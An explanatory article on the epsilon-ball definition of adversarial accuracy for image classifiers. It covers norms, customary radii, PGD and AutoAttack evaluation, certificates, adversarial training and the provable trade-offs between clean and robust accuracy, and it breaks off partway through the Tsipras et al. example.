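# The epsilon-ball definition of adversarial accuracy and its conflict with clean accuracy at large radii

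## What is the epsilon-ball definition of adversarial accuracy, and why is the radius fixed?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Even when a classifier does very well on ordinary test pictures, someone who knows its inner workings can usually alter a correctly labelled picture, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point within a fixed distance of the input. This distance is called the radius and written epsilon or ε. Much of the literature calls the same measure adversarial accuracy or standard adversarial accuracy, and some papers call it astuteness.

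### From one picture to a score

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example, a photograph of a panda altered so that GoogLeNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, labelled it a gibbon. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value one small step in that direction. The step was 0.007 on the network's own number scale, which corresponds to the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture as an example of an unnoticeable perturbation.

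Such a small step works because an image has so many pixel values. In a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, a step of ε in the right direction at every value shifts the sum by ε × m × n. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If each value moves by 8/255, about 0.031, the sum shifts as much as if one value of average weight had moved by about 96, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums to be vulnerable for the same reason.

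Comparing perturbations requires a norm, a rule that turns thousands of pixel changes into a single length. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm is the straight-line distance across all the values. The changes a given radius allows depend on the norm. Under the l2 norm with a radius of 0.5, an attacker may change one value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.5, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each. Under the l-infinity norm with a radius of 8/255, the attacker may change every value, but each by at most 0.031, which allows an l2 distance of up to about 1.74.

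Given a norm, the epsilon-ball B(x, ε) around an input x is the set of all points x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. (For images one also requires every pixel value of x′ to stay between 0 and 1.) Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, and y for the true label of x. Then:

clean accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) with f(x) = y

robust accuracy at ε = share of test pairs (x, y) with f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε)

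Adversarial accuracy is a worst-case measure. A single misclassified point anywhere in the ball makes the input count as an error, even if such points are so rare that a test with random noise would miss most of them. Since x lies in its own ball, adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and the two are equal at a radius of zero. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) gives a more general definition using an adversary region R(x), the set of points to which the attacker may move x. The ball is one possible choice of region, and almost everyone uses it.

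### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

The formula for robust accuracy compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original picture, regardless of what the altered picture x′ shows.

The content of the altered picture does matter under a broader definition of an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, whether or not it is a small change to an existing input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as an input x′ constructed so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′), where O is an oracle that gives the true label of any input. In practice the oracle is human judgement, and people may also answer that a picture shows none of the listed classes.

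The bounded definition starts from an input x that the model f labels correctly. A point x′ is an adversarial example if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The definition uses the oracle only to label x.

Inside the ball, the bounded and broad senses of error coincide if we assume that every point has the same true label as the centre, or O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε). If this assumption fails at some x′, as it must when the radius is large enough, a classifier can give x′ its true label and still be counted as wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that the standard measure also implicitly assumes that the same ε is adequate for all data points.

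Even where the assumption holds, the bounded definition is much narrower than the other one. Gilmer and colleagues trace the interest in tiny changes to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that a network could give a new label to a picture that looked identical to a person. The result was surprising, but Gilmer and colleagues think it is a poor model of an attacker. Their example is someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. This person may crop the video, put a border around it or film a television screen. Viewers will tolerate these changes, so the copy doesn't need to stay within 0.031 of the original at every pixel.

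Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real threats. They defend testing against them because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, although a model that withstands small perturbations may still fail against a realistic attacker. This seems right for the panda, but it again assumes that the perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. If it does, the model's "failure" is not evidence of weakness.

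### Why fix a radius at all

The most practical reason for using an epsilon-ball is that it supplies labels for points nobody can label in advance. An attack program tries many points around every test picture, and its choice of points depends on the model under attack. Tramèr and colleagues say the broad definition has been hard to work with because it relies on the oracle. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described a solution. They compared training on perturbed pictures to a procedure in which the model selects new points for a human to label, but they replaced the human with a rule of thumb that copies the label from a nearby point. The epsilon-ball definition applies this rule to every point within a stated distance of the test picture.

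A stated range also makes claims about robustness testable. Carlini and colleagues observe that an unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the network's weights or redraw the picture, and no defence can withstand that. But if researchers claim only that their model resists "small" changes, it is unclear what would refute them. Once they name a norm and a radius, a single misclassified point x′ inside the ball refutes the claim for that input. If they claim robustness up to an l2 distance of 1.5, an attack that needs a distance of 2 may be interesting but does not refute the claim. A ball is also mathematically convenient because it gives an attack a boundary to stay inside and a proof a definite set of points to cover.

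A fixed radius also makes robust accuracies from different papers easier to compare. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model for a given dataset and norm at the same radius.

Robustness can also be measured without a preset radius. Carlini and colleagues describe finding the distance from each input to the nearest point that the model gets wrong, then reporting the average or median. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs for which this distance is greater than ε, so fixing a radius gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the curve.

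### Where the usual radii come from

Goodfellow and colleagues gave reasons for the earliest radii. For ImageNet, they argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, at least where the classes are well separated, because 8-bit images discard differences that small. This is why their panda example used a radius of 0.007. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a far larger radius of 0.25 because the pixels are nearly binary. At that radius, the blank paper can darken to at most 0.25 and the ink can fade to 0.75, and they reported that people read such digits without difficulty.

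Most of the customary radii came later. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an l-infinity radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They say that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, and that the l-infinity ball is a natural notion which others had recently studied. Their main text gives no argument for either value, but it does mention an upper limit. They object to an earlier paper's results at a radius of 0.7 because an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which would fool any classifier.

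A radius of 8/255 is eight times the smallest difference the image file can record, so the argument from sensor precision does not justify it. The justification for 8/255 is that people would still give the perturbed image its original label, which we can only test by asking them.

Work on MNIST has since used radii from about 0.1 to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues treat perturbations below 0.1 as very small and discuss a model proven robust at 0.4. They chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had made models robust at non-negligible radii. The customary MNIST radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 radius, and their reason for choosing MNIST suggests that part of this gap may reflect what training could achieve on each dataset, as well as what people can see in it.

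Early tests on ImageNet used a wide range of radii. Kurakin and colleagues ran the one-step attack at radii from 2 to 32, apparently in units of 1/255, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Croce and colleagues settled on 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with 0.5 for the l2 norm on CIFAR-10. They justify these as thresholds from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball, and do not derive them themselves. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still calls 8/255 the most common case for CIFAR. Of all these papers, only the first gave a reason for a specific number, and its numbers are not the ones in use. Carlini and colleagues' checklist advises authors to think carefully about any such bound and justify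 it, but in practice most authors cite convention.

### How to estimate the score

Nobody can check every point in an epsilon-ball. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can move up or down by at most eight whole steps, it has 17 options, so the number of candidate images has more than 3,700 digits. Exact methods that avoid checking every point are also impractical in general because, as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers search the ball for an image that the model misclassifies.

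The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues made the usual choice. It needs a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. From a starting point, either x itself or a random point in the ball, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: for each pixel value, whether the loss rises or falls as the value rises, and how steeply. The weights of the network stay as they are. For the l-infinity norm only the sign of the gradient counts, and every value moves by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss. If this has carried the picture outside the ball, the program projects it back to the closest point inside. Then it repeats:

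x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where Π stands for the projection. Follow one pixel with the value 100 out of 255, a radius of 8 and a step of 2, which are the settings of Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection sets it back to 108. Should the gradient then change sign, because other pixels have moved in the meantime, it goes down to 106. The one-step method behind the panda is the same procedure with a single step of full size ε and no repetition.

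Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the balls around a handful of pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. But they tested only a few networks, and Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can fail on others. One cause is its fixed step size. Another is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the true label approaches certainty. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but the gradient then rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly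 this condition. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack began to find errors.

Cross-entropy is also only a stand-in for error. With three classes, a correctly classified point where the true label gets 36% and the others get 32% each has a higher loss than a misclassified point where the true label gets 45% and another label gets 55%.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. They run in sequence, each on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The step starts at twice the radius. At certain checkpoints, if too few recent steps have raised the loss, the program halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far. The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, which is the gap between the true label's score and a rival's,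 divided by another gap between scores so that multiplying all scores by a constant does not change the loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The last, Square Attack, only queries the model and does not use gradients, which guards against models whose gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every error. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues also record the result of any outside attack that lowers accuracy further. They exclude models with random components or with gradients that are zero by design, for which a standard attack would be least reliable.

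If an attack finds an error in the ball around x, that input does not count towards robust accuracy, but an attack that finds no error may have missed one. The share of inputs for which an attack finds no error is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

A certificate is a proof, for one input and one radius, that no point in the ball changes the model's label. Typically, one bounds how much the output scores can change within the ball. If the true label still has the highest score in the worst case this bound allows, no attack within the ball can succeed. Otherwise, the input may still be safe, because the bound is usually loose. The share of inputs certified this way is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If an attack finds errors for 40 of 100 pictures and certificates cover 45, robust accuracy on those 100 pictures is between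 45% and 60%.

Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because the lower bounds are often far below the true adversarial accuracy, especially for networks that weren't designed with certification in mind. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but add that a certificate covers only the particular inputs that have been checked and guarantees nothing about others. A certificate also proves only that the predicted label stays constant across the ball. Whether that label is correct at every point again depends on the assumption about the oracle.

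### Training against the same ball

The definition also supplies a method of training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each input by the largest loss anywhere in its ball:

minimise over θ the average, over (x, y), of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker chooses perturbations to maximize the loss, and the trainer chooses weights to minimize that maximum. In each round of adversarial training, the program takes a batch of training pictures, runs PGD against the current network, and replaces each picture with the highest-loss perturbed version it finds. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these perturbed pictures. Because this changes the network, the program runs PGD again for the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an earlier form of adversarial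 training in which half of the objective came from clean pictures and half from one-step perturbations.

Danskin's theorem justifies the adjustment for smooth functions. It shows that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues report that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training. If the loss came close to zero at every point of every ball, no permitted attack on the training data could succeed.

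The label y is always that of the unperturbed image, so training at radius ε teaches the network to assign that label to the entire ball, including regions that contain no training images.

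## What happens to robust and clean accuracy as the radius grows?

For a fixed classifier, clean accuracy does not depend on ε, and robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. This is because the ball of radius 0.2 around an input, for example, contains the ball of radius 0.1, including any misclassified point in it. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) express this in terms of adversary regions in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, where one attacker is stronger than another if its region contains the other's at every input.

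Using robust accuracy to choose or train a classifier can affect the resulting clean accuracy. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 may not be the best at 0.3, and the best one at 0.3 may have lower clean accuracy.

### Where the score ends up

The best attainable robust accuracy never drops below the share of the largest class, however large the radius. If cats are the largest class, a classifier that labels every input "cat" has robust and clean accuracy both equal to the share of cats, because its prediction never changes.

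At a large enough radius, no classifier can have higher robust accuracy than one that always predicts the most common class. Suppose every ball contains all the data, and the classifier gives some data point z the label c. Since z lies in every ball, every input of a class other than c has a point in its ball with the wrong label. Only inputs of class c can still count as correct, so robust accuracy is at most the fraction of the data in class c.

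This argument needs only one point that all the balls share, so the limit applies before the balls cover everything. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, but at a radius of 0.5 every ball already contains the uniform grey image that Mądry and colleagues had in mind when they objected to a radius of 0.7. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10% on it at a radius of 0.5 or more. A classifier that always answers "cat" reaches that maximum. At a radius of 1, any classifier that gives more than one answer has a robust accuracy of zero, because every ball contains images that it labels differently.

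### Two points and two thresholds

The conflict with clean accuracy begins well before that, as two points from an example by Kim and colleagues show. The point (1,1) belongs to class A, the point (2,1) belongs to class B, and the l2 distance d between them is 1.

At a radius of 0.4 the two balls are disjoint. A vertical boundary halfway between the points labels both balls correctly, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100%. At a radius of 0.5 the balls touch at (1.5,1). A classifier can give that point only one label, so one of the two balls must contain an error, and the best attainable robust accuracy drops to 50%.

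Clean accuracy need not suffer yet. At a radius of 0.7, a classifier can give label A to the whole ball around (1,1) and label B to everything else. The point (2,1) is outside that ball and keeps its correct label, so clean accuracy is 100% and robust accuracy 50%. (The halfway boundary now has a robust accuracy of zero, since the attacker can push either point across it.)

Once the radius reaches 1, the ball around (1,1) contains (2,1), so a classifier that is robust at (1,1) must mislabel (2,1). A classifier that labels both points correctly has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that mislabels one of them can reach 50% on both clean and robust accuracy.

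| Radius, for d = 1 | Best robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy at that robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 and above | 50% | 50% |

If two points of different classes are a distance d ≤ 2ε apart, their ε-balls meet, so at most one of the points can be robustly correct, though both can be cleanly correct. If d ≤ ε, each point lies in the other's ball, so a classifier that is robustly correct on one makes a clean error on the other.

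The conditions d ≤ ε and d ≤ 2ε are easy to confuse. Kim and colleagues state the condition d ≤ ε but then attribute the trade-off to overlapping adversary regions, which already occur at d ≤ 2ε. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) likewise attributes a loss of accuracy to intersecting balls. On a given set of data points, however, an intersection by itself lowers only robust accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) is more careful. It examines an earlier theoretical example in which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy, and finds that the result holds only when ε is at least 2r, the distance that separates the classes in r-separated data. This is the condition d ≤ ε with d = 2r.

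### When the data can force a trade-off

The two-point case generalises to any finite set of data points, each with one true label, and to any adversary region R(x) that contains x. A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on these data is unavoidable only if some data point lies in the adversary region of a point of another class.

To see why, suppose that for every point x, all the data points in R(x) belong to the class of x. Take a classifier with the highest attainable robust accuracy, and change its answers only at the data points, so that each one gets its true label. If x was robustly correct before, the classifier already gave the class of x everywhere in R(x), so the change alters nothing there and x is still robustly correct. The new classifier therefore keeps the highest attainable robust accuracy and has 100% clean accuracy.

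The condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, if ε is 1 and four points lie on a line, with class B at −1.5, class A at 0, class B at 1 and class A at 2.5, then the two middle points lie in each other's balls. A classifier can still label all four points correctly and make the two outer points robust, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. No classifier can exceed this, because the two points on the left are only 1.5 apart, so at most one of them can be robust, and the same is true of the two on the right. When the outer points are robust, the middle points are robust errors however they are labelled, so labelling them correctly doesn't lower robust accuracy.

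Whether commonly used radii are large enough to meet the condition depends on how far apart the classes are in real datasets. If each point's adversary region excludes everything closer to another data point, no radius meets the condition.

One step of the proof is artificial because it changes the classifier's answer at isolated points. In the two-point example at a radius of 0.99, the classifier can label (2,1) correctly while giving label A to almost everything immediately to its left. New inputs of class B that fall there would get the wrong label. The criterion covers only a fixed list of inputs, so conclusions about other inputs depend on the distribution they come from.

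### Classes that overlap

In many distributions the classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either class and even the Bayes classifier makes some errors. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog.

In a simple case, the input is a single number x. Inputs in the positive class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean +2, and those in the negative class follow one with mean −2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of all inputs belong to the positive class. A classifier with threshold t labels inputs above t as positive and those below t as negative.

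Without an attacker, the best threshold lies where an input is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the means are +m and −m, the positive curve at t is e^(2mt) times as high as the negative one. Weighting the curves by class share and setting them equal gives 0.3 · e^(2mt) = 0.7, or t = ln(7/3) / (2m). For m = 2, the threshold is 0.21. It is slightly above zero because negative inputs are more common.

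An attacker with radius ε does best to move every positive input down by ε and every negative input up by ε. The classifier then faces two bell curves with means +(2 − ε) and −(2 − ε), and the best threshold follows from the same formula:

t(ε) = ln(7/3) / (2(2 − ε))

The table gives the accuracies that result. The Bayes classifier keeps its threshold of 0.21, so its clean accuracy is 97.95% in every row.

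| Radius | Most robust threshold | Its clean accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 97.95% | 97.95% | 97.95% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 97.74% | 86.13% | 85.65% |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 96.11% | 74.70% | 71.72% |
| 1.9 | 4.24 | 70.38% | 70.00% | 57.23% |

At a radius of 1, the most robust classifier gains about half a point of robust accuracy over the Bayes classifier and loses about a fifth of a point of clean accuracy. At 1.9, it gains 13 points of robust accuracy and loses 28 points of clean accuracy. Its threshold lies more than two standard deviations above the mean of the positive class, so it answers "negative" to almost 99% of the positive inputs. As ε approaches 2, the threshold goes to infinity. From a radius of 2 onward, no classifier has higher robust accuracy than one that always answers "negative", which scores 70% on both measures,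 even though no ball comes close to covering all the data.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves the general version, for inputs with any number of dimensions, an l2 attacker and two Gaussian classes with the same spread in every direction. The most robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the same two classes with each mean moved ε towards the other.

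A more complicated boundary cannot do better than a flat one in this setting. The proof starts with any classifier and considers the region where it answers "negative". The attacker succeeds on every positive input within ε of this region. Among all regions that hold a given share of a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it is expanded by ε in every direction. The proof therefore replaces the "negative" region with a half-space that holds the same share of the positive inputs, and does the same for the "positive" region with the negative inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on distinguishing two distributions, these two half-spaces together cover all of space. Trimming their overlap leaves one flat boundary with clean and robust accuracy at least as high as the original classifier's. A deeper network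 or more data therefore cannot remove the trade-off in this setting.

### Why the class shares matter

If each class had a 50% share, the logarithm in the formula would be ln(1) = 0, and the best threshold would be zero at every radius below 2. Clean accuracy would stay at 97.72%, while robust accuracy would fall to 84.13% at a radius of 1 and 53.98% at 1.9. No other classifier would have higher robust accuracy at those radii, so there would be no trade-off with clean accuracy.

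This happens because the attack makes each input less informative about its class, so the best guess depends more on which class is more common. The guess increasingly favors the larger class, unless the classes are equally common, in which case their frequencies give no reason to favor either.

The trade-off doesn't always disappear when the classes are equally common. For two such Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues find that the best classifier can still change with the radius if the shape of the attacker's ball doesn't match the spread of the data. Suppose each input has two features with standard deviation 1. Their means are +2 and +0.5 in the positive class, and −2 and −0.5 in the negative one. The Bayes classifier weights the features 4 to 1 and has a clean accuracy of 98.0%. An l-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.5 can shift each feature by 0.5, which removes the difference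 between the classes in the weaker feature. The most robust classifier therefore ignores that feature, and its clean accuracy is 97.7%.

The classifier that uses only the stronger feature has a robust accuracy of 93.3%, against 92.7% for the Bayes classifier. These figures follow from a formula for linear classifiers, which *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives from how far an l-infinity attacker can shift a weighted sum.

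A third class can make the change abrupt. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes in a row, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The middle class is vulnerable from both sides. Hardly any of its members can be robust unless the classifier reserves an interval wider than 2ε for it, and widening that interval exposes more members of the outer classes to attack. In their example, the classifier has higher robust accuracy if it never assigns the middle label, but it then misclassifies every clean input from that class. They also show that a small change in the means, the shares or the radius can make the best classifier switch from using three labels to two.

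### Limits that hold for any data

Outside such models, nobody knows the best robust classifier, but pairs of nearby inputs with different labels still put an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

The simplest limit comes from random pairs. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently, and let q be the chance that they lie within ε of each other and have different labels. Whenever this happens, x cannot be robustly correct while x′ is cleanly correct. Because the draws are independent, the chance of x being robustly correct and x′ cleanly correct is the product of the two accuracies. Therefore:

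robust accuracy × clean accuracy ≤ 1 − q

This inequality holds for any number of classes and any classifier, but it is weak. In the two-point example at a radius of 1, half of all draws pick the two different points, so q is 0.5. The inequality then allows a classifier with 100% clean accuracy to have 50% robust accuracy, but its robust accuracy would actually be zero.

Bhagoji and colleagues get a sharp limit on robust accuracy by choosing the pairs deliberately. They take the same number of data points from two classes and connect any two points of different classes that are at most 2ε apart. A classifier can be robustly correct on at most one point in each connected pair. They then select as many connected pairs as possible without using any point twice, which is called a maximum matching. Each selected pair contains at least one robust error, and no error is counted twice because the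 pairs share no points. If each class has 2,000 points and the matching has 300 pairs, at least 300 of the 4,000 points are errors, so robust accuracy is at most 92.5%.

This limit is attainable. The König–Egerváry theorem for such graphs implies that some set of 300 points contains an endpoint of every line. Without those points, no two of the remaining 3,700 balls overlap if they belong to different classes, so a classifier can label every one of those balls correctly throughout.

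Matching points at distance 2ε bounds robust accuracy but not clean accuracy. Matching them at distance ε bounds the sum of the two. If one point in such a pair is robustly correct, the other is a clean error, so each pair contributes at most two of its four possible successes (two clean and two robust). With k matched pairs among N points, clean and robust accuracy therefore sum to at most 2 − 2k/N. For the two-point example at a radius of 1, this gives the correct value of 100%.

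For whole distributions, the counterpart of a matching is a coupling, a rule that pairs the inputs of one class with those of the other until it has used up all the probability on both sides. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, write D(ε) for the smallest share of pairs that any coupling leaves more than 2ε apart. For two equally common classes they prove:

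best robust accuracy = ½ (1 + D(ε))

Bhagoji and colleagues prove essentially the same theorem. Finding the best coupling is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of how to match one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for a pair of inputs within 2ε of each other and 1 for a pair farther apart. Any coupling gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. For the Gaussian classes with equal shares, pairing each negative input x with the positive input x + 4 puts every pair exactly 4 apart. At a radius of 2, every pair is therefore within 2ε, so D is zero and the best robust accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

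Bhagoji and colleagues also computed their limit for real images, using 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Under the l-infinity norm, the classes were so far apart that the limit was of little interest. Under the l2 norm, networks adversarially trained on the same data fell short of the limit, and the gap widened as the radius grew. Training stopped converging at radii above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10 needs by far the largest radius of the three before the limit falls to the level of guessing. The definition of adversarial accuracy can't explain why training failed to converge, because the matching already counts every robust error that the definition forces on these pictures.

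Zhang and Sun use random noise to derive an upper limit on robust accuracy. A classifier that is right everywhere in a ball is also right at a random point in it. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the accuracy of the Bayes classifier on inputs blurred by random noise from the ball, and blurring makes the classes overlap more. On its own, this argument gives a loose limit because it replaces the worst point in the ball with an average one. For the equally common Gaussian classes at a radius of 1, the limit is 95.9%, while the true maximum is 84.1%. Zhang and Sun add a term for the boundaries between classes and report that their limit on certified accuracy falls as the radius grows on every dataset they tried. For real images, they have to estimate the distribution from samples, so the accuracy of their limits depends on that estimate.

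### How far the boundary moves at small radii

The Gaussian example suggests that a small radius does little harm to clean accuracy. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a much wider range of distributions. It compares the region where the Bayes classifier assigns one of two labels with the region where an optimally robust classifier assigns that label. Within any bounded part of the input space, every point of each region is within C · √ε of the other region, where the constant C doesn't depend on ε. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the bound improves to C · ε.

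The theorem covers every norm and radii up to 1, and it places no restriction on the form of the classifier. Its other conditions concern the data:

- Inputs can occur everywhere in the space, and the density of each class is continuous and has limited steepness near the Bayes boundary.
- The gap between the two densities, weighted by class share, grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Without this condition there could be a wide zone where both classes are equally likely, and the boundary could wander about in it at no cost.
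- The Bayes boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes. For the better rate it must be smooth in a sense that depends on the norm, and under the l-infinity norm some shapes with corners qualify.

The best robust boundary differs from the Bayes boundary by an amount of order ε because the two balance the class densities at different points. A slight shift in the robust boundary changes robust correctness only for inputs at distance ε from it, on either side. At the best position the gains and losses cancel, so the density of one class at distance ε on its own side equals the density of the other class at distance ε on the opposite side, apart from a correction for curvature. At the Bayes boundary, the two densities are equal at the same point. Densities of limited steepness change by an amount of order ε over a distance of ε, so the boundary moves by an amount of that order to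 restore the balance.

This argument is heuristic because it assumes the robust boundary is smooth, which nobody knows in advance. In their proof, Morris and colleagues suppose that part of the robust region sticks out too far. They show that cutting a ball out of that part would raise robust accuracy, so a classifier that maximizes robust accuracy cannot have such a part. Their examples indicate that neither rate can be improved, although they offer only a heuristic calculation for boundaries with corners.

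The "geometric accuracy" in their title is a distance between regions. Clean accuracy typically falls less than one would expect from this distance, because inputs next to the Bayes boundary are almost as likely to belong to one class as to the other, so mislabelling them barely lowers accuracy. If the boundary moves by a small distance w, clean accuracy falls by an amount of order w². In the Gaussian example with a 30% share, the threshold moves by 0.21 at a radius of 1, and clean accuracy falls by only 0.0021.

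Dobriban and colleagues prove that with unequal class shares, no classifier is best on both clean and robust accuracy. This is consistent with the result of Morris and colleagues, who limit how far apart the best classifiers for the two measures can be at small radii. Their theorem doesn't cover the collapse at radius 1.9 or the constant answer from radius 2 onwards.

The theorem is less informative for images than its rates suggest. An earlier result by two of its three authors had the rate ε^(1/(d+2)), where d here is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and a radius of 8/255, that rate is 0.999, which is hardly a limit. The new rates don't involve d, but for smooth boundaries the constant C still grows roughly in proportion to d. No two images are more than 1 apart in the l-infinity norm, and 3,072 times 8/255 is about 96, so the limit is informative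 for CIFAR-10 only if the remaining factor in C is below about one hundredth.

A second theorem in the same work gives the same rates, with high probability, for classifiers that maximise robust accuracy on a finite sample. The required sample size grows like (1/ε)^(kd), where d is the dimension and k is between 1.5 and 3. In ten dimensions, with a radius of 0.1 and k = 2, this is on the order of 10^20 examples.

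## Do the radii used in benchmarks already force a trade-off?

Adversarial training at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 lowers a network's clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports clean accuracy of 95.29% for a network with ordinary training and 85.49% for the same network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. The distances between images show that the definition of robust accuracy does not force this loss on the images in the dataset. It is much harder to settle whether the definition forces a loss on new images.

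### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss may be unavoidable. It describes an artificial problem with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one fairly reliable feature, which equals the class label with probability p, say 95%, and the opposite label otherwise. Each input also has d weak features, which follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 and mean +η in the positive class and −η in the negative class, where η is small.

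Each weak feature carries almost no information about the class, but their average is very informative because averaging d independent features shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the mean of this average lies three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that uses only the sign of the average is then right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable feature alone.

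An l-infinity attacker with a radius of 2η can subtract 2η from every weak feature of a positive input. This moves their mean from +η to −η, so they look exactly like the weak features of a negative input. The classifier that relies on their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. With 3,072 weak features, η is 0.054 and the radius is 0.108. A change of that size barely affects the reliable feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

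A classifier that combines both kinds of feature runs into the same problem. Consider inputs whose reliable feature is +1 but whose weak features look negative. About 5% of clean negative inputs are of this kind, and so are 95% of attacked positive inputs. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so to be right about the attacked positive inputs it has to be wrong about the clean negative ones. Each point of clean error it accepts here buys at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean error δ satisfies:

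robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

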